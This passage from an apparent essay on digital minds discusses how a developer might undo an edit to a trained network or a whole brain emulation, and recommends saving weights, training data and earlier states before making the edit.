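The reference model is also an odd standard here. A mind that had stayed shy would have skipped most of the parties, so training θ0 on the year's experiences gives it memories of a life it would not have led. Those memories might make it more sociable, just as harmless facts about a person can lead a model to adopt that person's character.

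### Whole brain emulations

Some digital minds might be whole brain emulations rather than trained networks. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical software model of a particular brain, made by scanning that brain in detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that building one requires knowledge of the brain's parts and how they interact, but little understanding of why the whole works. One of their criteria for success is that the emulation retains most of the original brain's memories and skills.

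Full restoration would need equally little understanding, because a saved copy works as a backup even if nobody knows which connections produce the shyness. Partial reversion is less certain. No experiments have tested weight arithmetic on an emulation, and the results from trained networks might not carry over, for several reasons.

Subtraction requires every number in one checkpoint to have a counterpart in the others. A neural network's checkpoints meet this condition, but a brain gains and loses connections as it learns, and a faithful emulation would too. The emulation's saved state would also contain more than connection strengths. The experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted mostly expected an emulation to need to represent the firing of individual neurons, and possibly the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Much of this is momentary activity, which can be chaotic even in a system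 of three neurons, so the difference between two saved states would mix lasting changes with the activity under way when each was saved.

Repeating the later learning would be difficult too. A developer could restore the shy emulation and play it a recording of the year's sights and sounds, but it would hear people answering remarks it had not made. A language model can at least train on both sides of a saved conversation.

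*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future in which emulations can afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their subjective time, but brains are still too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks. Frequent copies would not solve the problem of the shy mind, because the only copies without the edit were saved before it and so lack the year of friendships.

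A tweak might be easier to reverse if it were a single setting, such as the strength of one chemical signal. Resetting it would leave the stored memories in place, much like deleting an adapter that had stayed attached and frozen. But anything the mind learned while the tweak was in place could still depend on it.

### Preparing for a reversion

The best time to prepare is before the edit. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that developers of the most advanced AI systems preserve enough information to reconstruct them later. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each running copy when it ends. Otherwise, they could save the pre-trained model with the training data, random seeds and other inputs needed to recompute that state exactly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of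 running the system on storage.

The aim is to make it possible to revive these systems and improve their lives, but a developer could also use the same materials to train the reference model.

For a trained network, the experiments suggest these preparations:

- Save the weights both immediately before and immediately after the edit.
- Keep the original conversations and other training data, with dates, as well as any summaries. Goyal and Ray's failed repairs show how little a summary alone can restore.
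- Put the edit in a separate module if possible, and train later memories without it when the material allows.
- Write facts in a fixed format, and record what an event meant at the time in a field of its own. The reverted mind can then at least read its earlier judgement.
- Record how θ0 behaves in many situations, including some that involve friends or familiar subjects, so that there is a target to aim for.
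- Try the reversion on a copy, and test that copy's memories of events and its reactions to them as well as its facts and skills.

These preparations are of little use if the edited mind no longer wants to go back. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a change to a mind's motives can last because it removes the mind's wish to reverse it. One safeguard they propose is to let earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of later modifications and approve or veto them. The developer would then have to keep a runnable copy of θ0 and a record of what the mind did after the edit.
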